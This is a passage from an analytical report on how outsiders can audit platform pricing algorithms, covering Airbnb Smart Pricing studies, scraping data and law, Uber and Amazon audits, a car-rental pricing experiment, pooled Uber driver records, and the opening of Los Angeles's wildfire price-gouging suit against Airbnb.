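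Huang found that the tool would lower prices and Hanazawa found that it would raise them, but these findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Huang compared hosts who set their own prices and count their costs with a tool that maximises each listing's revenue. In the two-flat example, the price falls from $142 to $120. Hanazawa compared the same kind of tool with one that maximises total revenue, and the price rises from $120 to $150. In both studies, the assumed objective largely determines the direction of the price change in advance.

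Real prices could help show which objective Airbnb uses. Suppose the second host in the example also switches on the tool. If the tool maximises each listing's revenue, the first flat's price falls from $123 to $120, because its neighbour has become cheaper. If it maximises total revenue, the price rises from $148 to $150. An investigator could check whether Smart Pricing users charge more or less as their neighbours adopt it. But the expected differences are only two or three dollars, and adoption may spread fastest where demand is already growing. The test would also require a reliable list of users.

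### What public pages leave out

Recommended prices appear in the host's private calendar, not on the page guests see. Scraping shows only the listed price, so a host who ignored a recommendation of $120 looks the same as one who never received it. Hosts' costs do not appear anywhere.

Public listings also omit booked prices. PriceLabs infers them from changes in each listing's calendar, according to its *Market Dashboard Methodology*. The inferred price can be wrong when prices change often. If a host cuts the price from $150 to $120 in the afternoon and a guest books that evening, a scraper that last visited in the morning will record a sale at $150.

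A night may also be closed because the host blocked it. Wang, Livingston and colleagues report in *Enhancing our understanding of short-term rental activity* that outsiders could distinguish booked nights from blocked ones until 2014, when Airbnb changed its website. The study of adopters in seven American cities dates the loss of this distinction to the end of 2015. AirDNA trained its models on data from before the change, and those data are becoming dated.

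In the two-flat example, counting blocked nights as sales makes demand look less sensitive to price than it is. With the neighbour at $120, raising a flat's price from $120 to $140 reduces its chance of a booking from 60% to 50%, an elasticity of 1. If the host also blocks a fifth of all nights, the calendar shows the flat as unavailable on 68% of nights at the lower price and 60% at the higher one, so the elasticity appears to be only 0.7. Putting that figure into the cost formula gives a negative cost, which is also what Hanazawa found. Blocked nights may partly explain Hanazawa's result, since Hanazawa calculated market shares from vacancies rather than bookings.

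Inside Airbnb, which supplied Huang's data, is the best-known free source of scraped listings. Murray Cox, whom UCLA describes as a community artist and activist, conceived the project in 2015 to show how Airbnb affects residential neighbourhoods. The project is still active, and its report *The Threat of Short-Term Rentals to Housing* (2026) includes mapped data for 165 cities and regions.

Inside Airbnb estimates bookings from reviews because the calendar does not identify them. Its *Data Assumptions* assumes that half of all bookings lead to a review. San Francisco officials had used 72% in one estimate and 30.5% in another, and Inside Airbnb chose a figure in between. The project then multiplies the estimated bookings by an average stay, using three nights where it has no better figure, and caps occupancy at 70%. For a flat with 30 reviews in a year, this gives an estimate of 60 bookings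 and 180 nights sold. The estimate would be 125 nights with a review rate of 72%, and would reach the cap of about 256 nights with a rate of 30.5%.

That is good enough to spot a flat that operates as a full-time hotel, which is what the project was meant to do, but far too rough to show whether a price cut attracted enough extra guests to pay for itself. In *Airbnb Data Collection*, Tom Slee, who ran an early Airbnb scraper, puts the error in the number of listings at 10% to 20% in most cases and says that income estimates are useful only for comparing listings with each other.

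Inside Airbnb publishes calendars monthly or less often, so it misses bookings made and cancelled between two scrapes. The University of Glasgow's Urban Big Data Centre has scraped Airbnb daily since 2020, according to its *Airbnb raw scraped data collection* (2025). Daily scraping catches more of the cancelled bookings and reduces the error in booked prices, but it cannot show recommended prices or costs.

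### Earlier audits of Uber and Amazon

Scraping works better when the platform sets the price itself. Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015), in *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, studied surge pricing, which multiplies fares when demand is high. They wrote a program that imitated Uber's passenger app, placed 43 copies of it across central San Francisco and midtown Manhattan, and recorded prices, waiting times and nearby cars every five seconds for four weeks. They tested the method on a simulation built from New York taxi ride records, where it detected 97% of the cars and 95% of the trips.

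They found that Uber divided each city into areas with separate surge prices and updated them every five minutes. From April 2015, some of their 43 copies of the app briefly showed different prices from other copies in the same area at the same time. Uber's engineers confirmed that a bug was sending out-of-date prices to random customers. No single passenger could have discovered the bug, because detecting it required many identical requests made at once.

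The audit could do this because the price on the screen came directly from Uber's algorithm. But Chen and colleagues could not measure how surge pricing affected drivers' profits. They could not tell a driver who had picked up a passenger from one who had gone home, so their count of trips was only an upper limit. Uber's app for drivers held more information, but using it required signing an agreement not to collect data from it, and the researchers declined to sign.

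Chen, Mislove and Wilson faced the same problem as Hanazawa in their second audit, *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016). They had to work out from prices alone which sellers used software. They checked the prices of 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes, looking for sellers who changed their price at least 20 times and closely followed a target, such as the lowest competing price. They found 543 such sellers, or 918 when they required only 10 changes.

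Neither number is certain, because the researchers had no list of software users to check it against. But publishing both shows how much the result depends on the cut-off. A similar check in Tokyo would show whether the results hold under a stricter definition of a Smart Pricing user. Amazon's sellers were also easier to identify, since following a competitor's price leaves a more distinctive pattern than daily price changes do.

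The Amazon audit also shows how hard it is to prove from outside that a platform favours itself. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict which seller Amazon would feature in the Buy Box, the panel through which most customers buy. It was right 75% to 85% of the time for products with many sellers. Price mattered most, but being Amazon also improved a seller's chances. The researchers warned that this didn't prove favouritism, because Amazon might have done well on factors they couldn't observe, such as sales volume.

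### The law on scraping for research

In the United States, no single law covers scraping. The main risks come from contract law, computer-crime law and copyright.

Most large platforms forbid scraping in their terms of use. *Web Scraping for Research* (Brown, Gruen and colleagues, 2024) says that a platform that sues over this generally has to prove that a valid agreement existed, that the scraper broke it, and that the platform suffered harm. Researchers who stay logged out are in a stronger position. In 2024 a California court held that Meta's terms did not cover logged-out scraping, even by a company that had accepted them for its own accounts. Another court found that a non-profit had not harmed X by scraping information the public could already see.

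The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Proskauer's *Such Scraping “Plausibly Falls within the Ambit of the First Amendment”* describes a court challenge to the law by researchers who wanted to test housing and job websites for discrimination. In 2020 the court ruled that breaking a site's terms is not a crime under the act unless the researcher also gets past technical barriers. Brown and colleagues explain that courts have also found that the act does not apply to pages open to everyone.

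The most recent appeal ruling came on 4 August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon for its users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court lifted an order blocking the agent, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) notes that the case has gone back to the lower court.

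Hosts can see their own recommended prices, so volunteers could install a browser extension that sends these to researchers. If a court applied this reasoning and treated the host as the one accessing Airbnb, the researchers would face less risk under computer-crime law. However, Brown and colleagues warn that volunteers who have accepted a platform's terms may break them by using such an extension.

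Copyright law can protect scrapers as well as threaten them. Skadden (2024) describes a ruling that X could not use state-law claims, including breach of contract, to stop a company copying public posts, because federal copyright law overrode them. Platforms have since tried other arguments, and ZwillGen's *Alternative Data* discusses Reddit's suit against Perplexity and the use of section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. A nightly price is a fact, not a creative work, but the page around it contains photographs and descriptions, so a researcher who bypasses a site's blocking system to reach the price could still face a section 1201 claim.

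British law is more explicit. Wang and colleagues explain that a copyright exception for non-commercial research lets researchers copy and analyse pages they may lawfully view, but not share the raw data. The Glasgow team therefore publishes its code and summary tables. Chen and colleagues could not make their data public under Uber's terms, but they offered part of it to researchers at established institutions. Anyone who wants to check a result may have to scrape the site again, after the prices have changed.

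## When a car-rental marketplace took over pricing: what sellers' reactions reveal

Huang could only simulate how hosts would react if a platform set their prices. Filippas, Jagabathula and Sundararajan (2021), in *The Limits of Centralized Pricing in Online Marketplaces*, report what real sellers did. They studied an unnamed platform where people rent out their cars, usually for less than a day. The platform takes a percentage of each rental, and owners had always set their own prices. About 70% of owners changed the price at most once a month, and most cars sat unused for over 70% of the time their owners offered them. The platform suspected that owners were pricing poorly, so it built an algorithm to maximise revenue, using owners' past prices and its own data on supply and demand.

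### The experiment

The platform tested the algorithm for about two months on 1,218 owners in one of its largest markets. Each owner had a 13.5% chance of losing all control over the price, a 13.5% chance of getting the platform's price with a slider that could raise or lower it by up to 30%, and a 73% chance of continuing to set their own prices. Apart from the first row, this table covers only owners who stayed.

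| Average over the experiment | Owner sets price | Platform sets price | Platform sets price, owner has slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who left the platform | 8.9% | 39.4% | 23.9% |
| Revenue per owner | $839 | $1,286 | $1,271 |
| Hours rented | 140 | 329 | 280 |
| Revenue per rented hour | $6.28 | $4.63 | $5.47 |
| Revenue per mile driven | $1.23 | $0.78 | $0.94 |
| Share of time owners offered the car | 64.5% | 57.4% | 57.5% |
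| Bookings that owners cancelled | 16.5% | 23.4% | 18.0% |

When the platform had full control of prices, owners who stayed earned 53% more, but their cars were rented for 135% more hours. Owners left at more than four times the usual rate. The slider roughly halved the increase in exits and cost almost no revenue.

Owners with the slider earned about 18% more per hour than those without it, but rented out their cars for about 15% fewer hours. These changes roughly cancel out, as they should when a price rises near the revenue-maximising level. But each revenue gain has a margin of error of about $160, which could hide a real difference between the two groups.

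The gains also overstate what would happen if every owner used the tool, because the cheaper cars probably took some rentals from other cars. After the experiment, the platform introduced the slider version across the whole market. Filippas and colleagues compared the change in revenue with the change over the same weeks a year earlier, and estimate that the tool raised revenue by 12% to 20%, far less than the 51% in the experiment. Even this estimate depends on a single comparison year, in which business fell during those weeks.

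The platform had planned to take full control and chose the slider only after seeing the results. This is some evidence about intent, since the managers gave back part of the control after learning that their prices were driving owners away. They also had a commercial reason to do so, because a platform that loses two in five owners in two months may soon run short of cars, even though full control raised average revenue by 57% with the owners who left included. *Pricing Control and Regulation on Online Service Platforms* argues from theory that neither platform-set nor seller-set prices are always better for a platform that earns commission.

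### The argument from exit

The case that these exits reveal a fault in the prices has four steps:

1. The platform's pricing caused the extra exits.
2. The owners who left were earning at least as much revenue as they would have earned at their own prices.
3. People leave when they expect to be worse off if they stay.
4. The leavers therefore cared about something other than revenue, such as costs, which the platform's price ignored.

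Random assignment provides good evidence that the pricing caused the exits. The groups were alike beforehand, and the difference of 30.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about six points.

The leavers' revenue is less certain because the 53% gain describes only owners who stayed, but the paper's averages allow a rough estimate. Under full platform control, all owners averaged $1,233 and those who stayed averaged $1,286, so the leavers must have averaged about $1,150 before they left. By the same calculation, owners who left while setting their own prices had earned only about $220. Their cars seem to have brought in very little, while most of those who left under the platform's prices were earning well.

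The leavers might have earned even more at their own prices. However, owners who kept control earned $784 on average, so this could be true only if the leavers normally earned more than twice as much as those who stayed.

It is reasonable to infer that owners who left were worse off, but counting exits misses owners who lost out and stayed. Dividing total revenue by total hours gives about $6.00 an hour for owners who set their own prices and $3.91 under full platform control. Ignoring commission, the platform's prices would reduce profit from about $420 to $300 for an owner with average rentals and a cost of $3 per rented hour. That owner still makes money, so has no reason to leave unless a rival platform offers something better. At a cost of $4 an hour, the owner would lose money and should leave.

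If owners left only because of their costs and had no rival platform to go to, nearly a third of them would have to face costs of roughly $3.91 to $6.00 an hour. Filippas and colleagues cite a median running cost of 30 cents a mile, or about $1.50 per rented hour here. Cleaning, inspecting the car and answering questions would have to add at least $2.40 an hour, or about $45 for a typical 19-hour rental. Some owners surely value their time that highly, but perhaps not a third of them.

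Huang says the San Francisco simulation is well in line with this experiment, and prices fell by 26% in both. But in the simulation, which included only costs, just 8% of hosts would have been better off leaving. Car owners may have had higher costs relative to their income, or other reasons to leave.

### Other reasons to leave

The simplest alternative explanation is that owners disliked losing control over prices. Filippas and colleagues tested this by comparing newer owners with the whole sample, reasoning that owners used to setting their own prices would mind more. Exits rose by about the same amount among the newer owners, and the researchers conclude that dislike of losing control matters less than costs. This test is weak because the newer owners had also joined a platform that let them set prices, and they may have wanted that control from the start.

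The slider doesn't show whether owners left over costs or control either, because it gave them both more control and higher prices. The platform could have separated the two by raising the prices it set by 15% for another group of owners, without giving them a slider. Fewer of these owners would have left if costs were the problem, while the increase would have made little difference if the problem was control.

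In a survey after the experiment, 78% of respondents under full control preferred setting their own prices, compared with 48% of those with the slider. Only about 31% of owners replied, and their answers fit either explanation. The platform also invited owners to describe their experience in their own words. These comments might have shown their reasons, but the paper doesn't report them.

Owners may also have misjudged demand. Someone who sees the price drop by a quarter might assume that income will drop too, and leave before the extra bookings arrive. The leavers' average of $1,150 suggests that many of them did get those bookings, but they may have believed they would have got the same bookings at the old price. The timing of the exits would help show why they left, since owners who left in the first few days could hardly have been reacting to extra work. The journal offers data files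 with *The Limits of Centralized Pricing in Online Marketplaces*, so other researchers may be able to check this.

Owners' worry about wear, or about the kind of renter that low prices attract, is different because it may reflect a real cost. The average rental lengthened from about 13 hours to 19 under full control. Revenue per mile also fell more than revenue per hour, so renters may have driven further in each hour. If cheap rentals are harder on the car, the owner's cost rises as the price falls, and the most profitable price is higher than one calculated by assuming a constant cost. The paper has no figures on damage or late returns, so it can't show whether owners were right to worry.

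If owners left because of the wear on their cars or the work of renting them out, the price was too low for them, and raising it would have helped. But the price might have been close to their best one if they left because they resented the change or misread demand.

### Learning from accepted recommendations

Hotel managers' responses to recommended prices are also useful evidence, because managers accept some recommendations at once, some late and some never. In *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2022) used the delays in acceptance to measure how guests respond to price. Their data covered about 14 months of prices, recommendations and bookings at nine European hotels that a pricing company advised.

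Suppose the company's software detects on Monday that demand for a week in August has risen, and recommends raising the price of a room from €140 to €150. The manager, busy running the hotel, doesn't update the price until Tuesday. Guests who book on Monday pay €140 and those who book on Tuesday pay €150, but demand is equally strong on both days, so a fall in bookings on Tuesday is a response to the price.

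Garcia and colleagues found that an extra €1 reduced bookings by about 1.2% in cases where managers accepted a whole week's recommendations at once. At €140, roughly the average room price, that is an elasticity of about 1.7. If €140 is the hotel's most profitable price, the formula used for San Francisco gives a cost of about €57, including the value of the chance to sell the room to someone else later.

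An investigator could use the same method on Airbnb's price tips, which hosts accept by hand. This would require the tips, the dates hosts accepted them, and the bookings. The method wouldn't work for Smart Pricing, which changes prices automatically, so there is no delay between a recommendation and its acceptance.

The method assumes that the recommendation already reflects everything the manager knows about demand. If a host rejected a low recommendation because of a wedding nearby, the result would have the same flaw as the low elasticity estimate that Huang discarded.

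### What overrides can show

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), by the same economists, examines when the hotel managers followed the advice. Managers changed a given price about once every 35 days, although the recommendation changed weekly. When they changed it, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time. When they chose their own price instead, they moved it by about 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation.

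Garcia and colleagues suggest that the software overstates its recommended price changes to get busy managers to act. They estimate that it recommends a change of about 12% when 10% would be best. This kind of bias makes both increases and cuts too large, rather than pushing prices in one direction.

The researchers also checked whether the recommendations were generally too high or too low. Managers who changed a price copied 94.1% of recommended increases and 94.4% of recommended cuts, and recommended prices were about equal to actual prices on average. The researchers found no sign of bias in either direction. They would expect a tool that ignored costs to recommend prices that were too low.

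However, this check could miss a constant bias. The main analysis uses only the cases in which the hotel's price initially matched the recommendation, which are about a third of the data. A manager who always charged 10% more than the software recommended would rarely appear in it.

By the end of the experiment on the car platform, 42% of owners with the slider had raised the platform's price and only 4% had lowered it. The slider moves just as easily in both directions, so convenience can't explain the difference. The owners who raised the price thought it was too low for them, as one would expect if the algorithm ignored their costs.

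That doesn't prove they were right. An owner with no costs who overestimated demand would also have raised the price. People may also override an algorithm because they distrust it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a pricing experiment in which participants often rejected recommendations, more often to set a lower price than a higher one, and suggests that aversion to algorithms may be one reason. Upward overrides also don't show whether the platform gains from its low prices or chose them deliberately.

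A lack of overrides does not show that sellers are content. About 55% of owners left the slider where it was, but while some may have liked the price, others may never have looked at it. Of the 18% who raised the price by more than 20%, some may have wanted to exceed the 30% limit.

Overrides would be better evidence of underpricing if they matched differences in cost, for example if owners who lived far from their cars raised prices most. Testing whether overriding increases owners' profits would be better still. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments at Zalando, an online retailer, to measure how managers' overrides of its pricing algorithm affected the business. A rental platform running a similar test would have to ask its sellers for their costs, whereas a retailer already knows what its goods cost.

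### Why outsiders can rarely repeat the experiment

The main weakness of the study of Smart Pricing adopters is that hosts chose the tool for themselves. The car-rental experiment avoids this by selecting at random which owners lost control of their prices, so its results include people who would never have volunteered. Owners who disliked the prices enough to leave still appear in the data as exits.

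Only the platform could take control of prices for a random group of owners and record every owner's revenue, mileage and cancellations. *How Effective is Suggested Pricing?*, which varied whether sellers received a suggested price, was also done with an e-commerce platform. A platform that suspects an experiment will embarrass it can decline to take part, so the published experiments may come from companies with less to hide.

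If a platform imposed its prices in one city first, outsiders could count the listings that disappeared from its public pages. But they could not see whether those sellers' revenue had risen, so they could not rule out that the sellers left simply because the new prices had lost them money.

Researchers could test an optional tool like Smart Pricing by paying hosts to let a coin toss decide whether they use it, then collecting earnings and costs from the hosts. In the two-flat example, one host would need 31 years at each price to make the comparison. With 100 identical flats at each price, it would take less than four months. Real flats differ, so an actual trial would need more of them.

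## Pooling sellers' own records: Uber drivers

Such a trial would depend on hosts handing over their own records. Uber drivers have already done this on a large scale. Their position differs from that of Airbnb hosts because Uber sets both the fare the passenger pays and the amount the driver receives, rather than recommending a price. Drivers can only take the trip or refuse it, so they ask how Uber divides each fare. Their case is useful here because they obtained transaction records from the company itself, which hosts and researchers usually lack.

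In Britain, Uber originally kept a fixed share of every fare, first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and across the rest of the country by that summer. The fare and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, so Uber's take rate (the share of the fare it keeps) varies too. Drivers' weekly statements stopped showing what passengers had paid, and Uber banned drivers from asking passengers.

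### How British drivers pooled their data

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips that 258 drivers made between 2016 and 2024. The Oxford researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. Drivers authorised the non-profit to request their personal data from Uber, as British law allows. Each reply contained 40 to 45 files, with no number linking a payment to its trip, so the researchers matched payments to trips by time.

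They also asked 15 drivers what was worth measuring. Partly as a result, they calculated hourly pay in two ways. One counts all the time a driver is available for work, the definition of working time that Britain's Supreme Court upheld in 2021. The other, which Uber prefers, leaves out time spent waiting for a request. Neither deducts fuel, insurance or other costs.

| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
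|---|---|---|---|
| Including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Most of the loss came from waiting. Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers were busy for about 60% of their available time before the change and 53% after. Some drivers blamed a recruitment drive, and more drivers would mean longer waits under any pay formula. Uber may still be partly responsible, since it controls recruitment and doesn't pay for waiting time.

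The researchers also followed 114 drivers who worked throughout both years. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, with 93 of them worse off and 21 better off. Binns and colleagues say this fall was larger than the one for all drivers, which makes sense only if the £18.52 and £17.07 figures are not adjusted for inflation.

### How Uber divided the fares

Uber's average take rate stayed at 25%, as the company had said, but the median rose to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

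Uber's average take rate can stay the same while most drivers get a smaller share. If Uber keeps 35%, 31%, 29%, 25% and 5% of five fares, the average is 25% but the median is 29%. The average also doesn't show which fares Uber takes the largest percentage from. If it keeps 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £40 fare, the average take rate is 25%, but Uber keeps £15.50 of the £50, or 31%. Binns and colleagues found in the drivers' records that Uber took a larger percentage of higher fares.

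They use it to explain why the amount Uber had left after paying the driver rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour on a trip. But the comparison starts in January 2020, when Uber's commission was still 20%. If half the trips in the earlier period were at 20% and half at 25%, an average of 25% in the later period would by itself raise that amount by 11%. The researchers also don't say whether they adjusted these amounts for inflation. British consumer prices rose by about a fifth between the two periods, so if the amounts are unadjusted and fares kept pace with prices, inflation and the earlier commission increase could explain most of the 38%.

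The take-rate data also omit what passengers paid from February 2022 to February 2023, apparently because Uber changed its systems after the Supreme Court ruling. The comparison therefore skips the year just before dynamic pricing, and anything else that changed in that year could have affected the result.

The researchers' evidence that pay became less predictable is weaker. They trained models on one year's trips and tested how well each predicted pay in another year. A model trained on 2022 trips failed completely on 2023 trips, which they attribute to dynamic pricing. But a model trained on 2017 trips explained 79% of the variation in 2023 pay, and one trained on 2019 trips explained 83% of the variation in 2024 pay. If dynamic pricing had made the old patterns useless, these models should have failed too. Peculiarities in some years' records may partly explain the results.

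Uber replied in TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) that it did not recognise the figures. It also said that British drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier, and that they receive a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber earned. Neither point contradicts the study, because total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if drivers work more hours, and a weekly average does not show the differences between trips.

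### FairFare and the American records

American drivers have pooled their records through *FairFare*, a web tool that researchers built with a Colorado drivers' union, which wanted evidence to support a bill on fare transparency. The researchers first proposed putting a code in each car that passengers would scan to enter their fare, but drivers objected that they could lose their Uber accounts if a passenger complained (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, *FairFare*, 2025).

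The tool instead uses Argyle, a company that retrieves payroll records. A driver links an Uber account once, and Argyle copies the complete trip history and updates it daily. To check the data, one researcher drove for Uber while another booked rides as a passenger. The amounts in Argyle matched what both of them saw in the app.

Forty-five drivers recruited by the union contributed records of 76,625 rides from 2017 to 2024. Uber's take rate averaged 30%. It peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24% in 2024. The researchers could not measure the effect of upfront pricing, the American system that sets fares and pay separately for each trip, because they could not tell exactly when Uber had introduced it.

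The records also showed that drivers overestimated Uber's share of their fares. They guessed that it was 55%, when it was 33%. They thought 21% would be fair.

One of the tool's rules makes the take rate look higher. Calacci and colleagues removed every ride on which Uber lost money, for example because it had given the passenger a discount. If five rides have equal fares, and Uber keeps 30% of the fare on four and loses 20% of it on the fifth, its average take rate is 20%, but removing the fifth ride raises the average to 30%.

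The union used the results in negotiations over the bill, which became law in 2024. Organisers believed the data had strengthened their case, although the researchers could not trace any particular wording in the law to it. Rides on which Uber kept 80% or more were more useful to the campaign than the average. An audit intended for sellers as well as campaigners should therefore publish all its results, including the unremarkable ones.

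### Why estimates of Uber's share disagree

Newer estimates are further apart. Business Insider's *Uber’s Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) reports an analysis by Len Sherman of Columbia Business School, who found take rates above 50% in some cities, compared with 15% to 20% a decade earlier. Uber said in January 2026 that it had kept an average of 21% in the third quarter of 2025. *Unpacking Uber & Lyft’s Predatory ‘Take Rates’* (2025), by the workers' rights group NELP, puts Uber's share at 42%, up from 32% before upfront pricing.

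Sherman's data cover about 50,000 trips but only three drivers, in Dallas, Miami and Tampa. That is enough trips to show accurately how Uber paid those three drivers. The data show much less about other drivers, because trips by the same driver share the same city, working hours and habits.

Comparing take rates also requires checking what each one counts as Uber's share. In the FairFare data, passengers paid $24.71 on average, of which $7.44 went to Uber as fees and $13.60 to the driver as base pay. The remaining $3.67 may include taxes, tolls and tips. Counting only the fees gives a take rate of 30%, while counting everything except the driver's base pay gives 45%. Uber's own weekly figures for British drivers exclude discounts to passengers and costs such as the London congestion charge, which Binns and colleagues did not subtract.

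### Comparing drivers under the old and new pay systems

In *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Kala (2025) used a larger collection of American records from the group behind FairFare, covering 1.9 million trips by 647 drivers. Some states kept the old per-mile and per-minute formula, so Kala could use them as a comparison group for the states that switched to upfront pricing in 2022.

The study is a preliminary draft, revised in April 2026, and its estimates of how much drivers lost range from $0.69 to $2.41 a trip. One of its main regressions puts the loss at $0.76, but the margin of error includes zero. The corresponding regressions show that passengers paid $2.60 less and drivers waited 1.6 minutes less between trips.

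If fares fell by $2.60 and driver pay by $0.76, the amount left for Uber, taxes and fees fell by $1.84, which doesn't fit a simple account of Uber taking more from each trip. Uber could still have gained by selling more trips. Drivers may not have lost much per hour. On the draft's averages, a driver earned $16.22 for a trip and the wait before the next one, which together took 33.6 minutes. The estimated changes would leave hourly earnings almost unchanged, at about $29. However, Kala also reports that hourly earnings in the markets that switched fell behind those elsewhere.

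Kala's larger claim is that Uber learns how little each driver will accept and adjusts its offers accordingly. After the switch, drivers who rejected fewer offers lost more pay per trip, and pay for similar trips varied more between drivers.

Drivers' choices could explain both results more simply. The new system also showed drivers the pay and destination before they accepted a trip. Even if Uber made identical offers to everybody, a driver who used this information to refuse the worst ones would earn more per trip than one who accepted everything. Kala recognises that drivers' choices affect their pay, but the data contain only completed trips, so they can't show whether Uber made different offers. The British results add to the doubt, because drivers there whose hourly pay held up tended to accept more offers, not fewer.

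### What volunteers' records can and cannot prove

Drivers unhappy with their pay are probably more likely to join an audit, as Binns and colleagues acknowledge. Their volunteers were also younger than British private-hire drivers in general. Comparing the same drivers before and after the change helps, but not if they joined because their pay had fallen.

If dynamic pricing had left half of all drivers worse off and half better off, drivers whose pay had fallen would need to have been about 4.4 times as likely to take part as the others to produce the study's 93 losers and 21 winners. That is possible in a project run with a campaign group, though it is a large difference. This selection bias may have been smaller for take rates, because drivers could not see them when they volunteered.

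*Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) uses records of 75,482 Lyft drivers, but its researchers could not see when a driver became available for work, so they counted time only from when the driver accepted a trip. The British files came from only 258 people but included the waiting time, which accounted for most of the fall in hourly pay.

The British study also had no comparison group, and passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed during the same period. Binns and colleagues say they therefore cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay. Oxford's own announcement, *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025), is less careful and says that dynamic pricing led to lower earnings. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, is also less careful and describes it as a system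 that reduces pay.

Worker Info Exchange has an interest in the result. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that a related foundation has filed a collective action in Amsterdam over Uber's pay algorithm, and that Uber categorically rejects the allegations. This interest justifies checking the study but not dismissing it, and the researchers have published their code and data.

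Even a perfect measurement of the take rate would not show what Uber's algorithm maximises. Suppose one passenger will pay £30 for a trip that a driver will make for £18, and another will pay £12 for a trip to a remote suburb that no driver will make for less than £16. A platform trying to maximise trips without losing money overall could keep £12 from the first fare and spend £4 of it on the second trip, giving take rates of 40% and −33%. A platform trying only to maximise profit might do the same, because refusing the second passenger could send a regular customer to a rival.

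### What hosts would need to log

Airbnb publishes its commission, so an audit should instead test whether a different price would have left hosts more money. Hosts can't work this out from past bookings, however many of them pool their records, because those records omit the recommendations they refused and what each night cost them. A useful log would contain the following for every night.

| What to record | Why it is needed |
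|---|---|
| Every recommended price, with the date and time | The tool may change its recommendation before the night sells |
| The price charged, and the host's minimum and maximum | Shows whether the host followed the advice or a limit changed it |
| Whether the night sold, when, and for how much | Allows a comparison of recommended and booked prices |
| Nights the host blocked, and cancelled bookings | Stops the audit from counting them as sales |
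| The host's cost for one more booked night, including time | Allows the audit to compare profit as well as revenue |

A recommendation in a host's calendar lasts long enough to copy, whereas Uber's offers disappear after 15 to 30 seconds, often while the driver is on the road, which is why the FairFare team gave up on collecting them. Recording the recommended price of every night in the coming year, every day, would produce more than 130,000 entries per home over a year. Recording each night's price only 60, 30, 14, 7, 3 and 1 days ahead would reduce this to about 2,200, plus an entry whenever the host accepts or changes a price. A program could collect most of these entries. Each night also needs its own label so that recommendations can be matched to bookings without guesswork.

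Hosts should record prices at the same hour, because demand can change during the day. Consumer Reports similarly asked volunteers to check ride-hailing fares for the same routes at the same moment, and found a median gap of 42.4% between the highest and lowest prices. A gap between two hosts' prices would prove less, because different homes can justify different prices, but simultaneous records would at least rule out a change in demand between the two readings.

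Costs are the hardest part to record honestly. Before any recommendation appears, an organiser could ask each host for the lowest payout they would accept for one more booked night, then compare the answer with cleaning bills and hours worked. Hosts who distrust Airbnb might still exaggerate their costs, so the audit should report its results for a range of assumed costs.

The log also needs some variation in price. On randomly chosen nights, hosts could charge the recommended price, and on the others 15% more. In the two-flat example, with the neighbour at $120 and commission ignored, the results would look like this:

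| Price | Chance of a booking | Expected revenue | Expected profit at a cost of $37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended: $120 | 60% | $72.00 | $49.80 |
| 15% higher: $138 | 51% | $70.38 | $51.51 |

The recommendation would look better in an audit that recorded only revenue. Including costs reverses the result for any host whose cost is above $18 a night. Detecting the difference would take 100 hosts with identical flats about seven and a half months.

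The organiser should recruit hosts before they have tried the pricing tool, and keep following those who switch it off. Otherwise the panel could fill up with hosts who already dislike the tool's prices, or lose hosts as soon as they stop using it. The organiser should also choose homes far enough apart that they don't compete for the same guests.

Such a panel could show that a recommendation was too low for its members, but not that Airbnb gained from it. In the example, the host is better off charging $138 than the lower recommended price, although the flat then brings in $1.62 less revenue a night. Some of the lost guests book the neighbour's flat, whose expected revenue rises by $3.60, so total revenue on the platform is $1.98 higher. If the neighbour isn't in the panel, the log will show only the $1.62 loss, and the low recommendation will look profitable for Airbnb.

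## The claim that the tool sets prices too high: Los Angeles v. Airbnb

In a lawsuit over prices after the wildfires of January 2025, the City of Los Angeles accuses Airbnb of setting prices too high through its Smart Pricing tool, whereas hosts mostly suspect that the tool sets them too low.

California's governor declared a state of emergency on 7 January 2025. This triggered section 396 of the state's Penal Code, which bars sellers of housing and other essentials from raising prices by more than 10%. The city attorney sued Airbnb under that law on 16 July 2025, according to the Los Angeles City Attorney's *Public Report Re* (2026), a monthly update to the city council. The Reuters reporter Stempel wrote that the complaint covered two to three thousand Airbnb properties in the city whose prices had allegedly risen by more than 10% between 7 and 17 January, before Airbnb disabled Smart Pricing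 in Los Angeles and Ventura counties. The city later put the number at 2,600 or more.

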